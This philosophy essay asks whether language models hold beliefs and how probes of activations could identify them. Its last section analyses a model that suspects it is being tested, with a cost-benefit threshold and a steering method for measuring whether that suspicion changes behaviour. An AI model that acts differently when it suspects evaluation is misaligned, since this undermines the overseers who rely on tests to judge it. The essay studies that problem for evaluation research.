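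It isn't obvious which individual a researcher should choose. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Simons Foundation, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. This view fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's credence depends partly on the reasoning it has already written.

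One conversation can still contain several characters, so another candidate is the character the model plays. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards these characters as an illusion, because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and only the text persists between them. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that a character emerges from the exchange between the user and the model, as each predicts what the other will do, rather than being located inside any one running copy of the model.

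Keeling and Street's argument that such characters have beliefs relies on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if describing it is more efficient than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, a "glider" is a shape that moves across the grid, and anyone who knows about gliders can predict the grid without tracking each cell. Keeling and Street suggest that predicting a conversation efficiently similarly requires attributing beliefs to a character.

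Keeling and Street accept that this doesn't work for every character. When Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in *Dungeons and Dragons*, we can predict some of what she says by attributing beliefs to the Queen, but a simpler and more reliable explanation mentions only Roberta and the other player. They think that characters in conversations with language models are different. I'm not sure that's true of the characters in the scripted argument about consciousness, because we can predict every reversal by assuming that the model produces arguments for whichever side it is assigned, without attributing beliefs to either character.

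Their view also limits what researchers can find in a model's activations. If the character's beliefs exist only in the exchange, no state inside the model is the belief, and researchers can find at most the model's contribution to it. They can avoid this problem by treating the trained model or one conversation as the bearer of the belief. In either case, the second premise is much weaker once researchers say whose belief they are looking for.

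### What the belief is about

Even if we know what holds the beliefs, two incompatible interpretations might fit everything the model does. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies this worry, from Quine and Davidson, to Chalmers's thought log. If several sets of beliefs and desires fit an agent equally well, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts to record, and the log will depend on the interpreter's choices.

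A standard result in decision theory shows how this can happen. Let p(s) be the agent's credence that it is in situation s, and u(a, s) how good it considers action a in that situation. The expected value of the action stays the same if we multiply each credence by a positive number k(s) and divide the values by the same number:

Σ p(s) · u(a, s) = Σ [k(s) · p(s)] · [u(a, s) / k(s)]

The only constraint on the numbers k(s) is that the new credences must add up to 1. Suppose one model has a credence of 0.5 that it is being tested and cares equally about what happens in tests and in real use. A second model has a credence of only 0.2 that it is being tested, but cares four times as much about what happens in tests as in real use. The two models make the same choices because the second also gives tests (0.2 × 4 = 0.8) and real use (0.8 × 1 = 0.8) equal weight. Their choices still match after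 new evidence, since a clue that is three times as likely in a test triples both models' odds that they are being tested.

The researcher needs a further constraint. One option is to assume that the credences are accurate, so that about half of the conversations where the reading is 0.5 should really be tests. Another is to trust the model's stated probabilities. The conference abstract concludes that we must either justify strict constraints like these or stop defining beliefs by whichever interpretation fits best. As in Karl's case, Lewis would have kept looking for constraints.

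A model's activations can provide evidence for one description over another that fits its behaviour equally well. In Othello, a researcher can label a square as "black" or as "belonging to the player whose turn it is". Each label can be translated into the other if you know whose turn it is, so the model's moves fit both. Yet probes for the two kinds of label gave very different results. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model, but it also gives a reason to prefer one kind of label over the other.

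### Beliefs that share the same storage

All of this assumes that beliefs could each have a separate state. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) questioned this assumption in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if certain neural networks are the right model of human memory, then people have no beliefs, but they took no position on whether those networks are the right model.

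According to Ramsey and colleagues, we ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also think that one belief can produce a particular effect while another plays no part in it. For example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is no longer running. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

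In a network that stores all its information across the same weights, no particular part is the belief about the hotel, so it seems that nothing could have made that belief active while the belief about the train stayed idle. Language models do store information across many shared weights, so this is a serious argument about the beliefs they have between prompts.

The argument is less convincing for activations, because two states can use the same numbers and still be separable. If an activation has two numbers, the direction (1, 1) could carry the belief about the hotel and (1, −1) the belief about the train. The activation (3, 1) would then have a hotel reading of 4 and a train reading of 2. Adding (1, 1) changes the activation to (4, 2), which raises the hotel reading to 6 and leaves the train reading at 2. A researcher could study Clouseau's inference in a model by erasing each direction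 separately. If erasing the hotel direction stopped the model from concluding that the butler was lying, and erasing the train direction didn't, the model had probably relied on the belief about the hotel.

This separation can't be perfect for everything a model knows. An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, so if each fact had its own direction, changing one would often affect others slightly. But researchers may not need to find a direction for every fact. In a footnote, Lewis suggests that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. On this view, researchers need one method that reads the model's attitude to any proposition, just as one thermometer can measure many temperatures. This is close to what Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires. However, finding such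 a method wouldn't show which belief produced a particular conclusion.

### What each reply gives up

One reply to the uniqueness argument is that states can be beliefs to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein treat their conditions as matters of degree. A researcher can then report that a state is accurate and uniform but that the model makes little use of it, without deciding whether it counts as a belief. This is often all a researcher needs. But it gives no yes-or-no answer, and readers may confuse how well a state fits the definition of belief with the credence it represents. A state can fit the definition very well and still represent a credence of 0.1.

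Lewis allows for near misses, so one option is to pick the state that comes closest to fitting the definition. This gives a single answer, but it requires weighing one failure against another, and the right weights depend on the purpose. Use matters most for predicting the model's actions, while uniformity matters most for applying a probe to questions nobody can answer. Researchers with different purposes might both be right to pick different states, so they should state their purpose before they see the results.

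Researchers can also replace belief with a narrower concept that some state does fit. Chalmers thinks that familiar attitudes like belief may need refining in this way, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. For example, in *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) define a belief state as a probability distribution over a space of related concepts, such as emotions, and follow how it changes as a model reads a story. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. Linear probes predicted these ratings well from activations recorded before the question, and steering the activations changed the ratings. The emotions were also arranged similarly in the ratings and the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances.

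The concept is precise and the results are good, but it is some way from ordinary belief. The researchers turned the model's probabilities for the eleven ratings into one number:

y = (1/10) Σ i · p(i)

A model that is certain the sadness rating should be 7 gets a y of 0.7, and so does a model split evenly between 4 and 10. The measure records how sad the model takes the story to be but not how sure it is, so y isn't a credence. A narrow concept can always identify something other than what the researcher was originally asking about.

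There may be no exact answer to whether the new concept should still be called "belief". Ramsey and colleagues compare cases from the history of science. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they described don't exist. When scientists replaced the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, however, they concluded that caloric doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling such cases apart, and that the judgment depends on how different the old and new things seem.

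Chalmers has more recently suggested speaking of quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it has genuine beliefs. This definition doesn't require any internal state, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply to it. It resembles Schwitzgebel's belief*, and it is useful for discussing questions such as whether a coding agent takes itself to be working on Linux.

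*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that the definition is too generous, because even ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person it talks to. It also argues that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a real one. The larger problem for finding internal representations is that quasi-belief is defined by behaviour, so knowing only that a model quasi-believes something gives us no reason yet to expect a probe to find it.

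### A model that voices suspicion of a test

Suppose a model is arranging a delivery to a hospital and writes in its reasoning, "This might be a test." It may only be considering the possibility, or it may suspect or believe that it is being tested. The people running the test should respond differently in each case, so it matters how well the definitions distinguish them.

The sentence alone is weak evidence. When a person sincerely asserts something, we normally infer that they believe it, but "might" commits the speaker to very little. The model may also not be asserting anything. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models understand the link between assertion and belief, using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but it is absurd to assert. It stops being absurd if the first half is a line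 the speaker has been asked to read aloud, because the speaker is then not asserting that half.

The 12 models mostly got this right. Telling them that the speaker was reading aloud made them much more likely to accept the sentence, by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning and 40 without. But when Zheng and colleagues asked the models what a speaker could say in various states of mind, and separately what state of mind a speaker must be in, the two sets of answers didn't match. The models seem to have learned a rule about odd sentences, which some of them named, rather than worked out what the speaker believed. The study concerned an imaginary speaker, so it doesn't show that models' own statements are insincere, but it makes it risky to assume that a model that has learned the rule also follows it when writing about itself.

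A better test is to look at what the model does. Suppose it can phone the hospital to confirm the address. The call has a cost c whether or not the situation is real, and a benefit B only if it is real. With a credence q that this is a test, the call is worth making when (1 − q) · B > c, or:

B / c > 1 / (1 − q)

The credences below are only illustrations, since nobody has fixed where suspicion ends and belief begins:

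| Attitude to "this is a test" | Credence q | The model phones if the benefit is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Entertains it | 0.05 | 1.05 times the cost |
| Suspects it | 0.4 | 1.67 times the cost |
| Believes it | 0.95 | 20 times the cost |

A researcher can find roughly where the model stops phoning by varying the benefit. Inferring q from that point assumes that the model doesn't care what happens to an imaginary hospital. A model might also phone every time because it has a policy of treating every situation as real. It would then accept that the hospital is real while suspecting that it isn't, which is probably what we want a model to do.

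To separate these, the researcher can look for an internal state and repeat the experiment on the backup. If the state is a suspicion, a search result confirming that the hospital exists should weaken it, while making the delivery more urgent should change only what the model does about it. The researcher should also check what the suspicion is about. A user writing a novel might present a fictional hospital without testing the model, and a test might reuse a real customer's request. If the state responds to the novel but not to the reused request, it represents something like "this is made up" rather than "this is a test".

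It is easier than usual to decide what holds the suspicion that a conversation is a test. The trained model can't believe that *this* conversation is a test, because it exists apart from any particular conversation. At most it has a standing belief that prompts of this kind are usually tests. The suspicion has to belong to the conversation or to the character in it, so its absence from another conversation wouldn't be a contradiction.

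If the state passes these checks and the model stops phoning at a benefit of about 1.7 times the cost, we can reasonably say that the model suspects a test. If our only evidence is the sentence in its reasoning, we should say only that the model raised the possibility. People who run safety tests often need to know only whether this state changes the model's behavior. They can find out by steering the state down and watching what the model does, even if they never agree on whether to call the state a belief.
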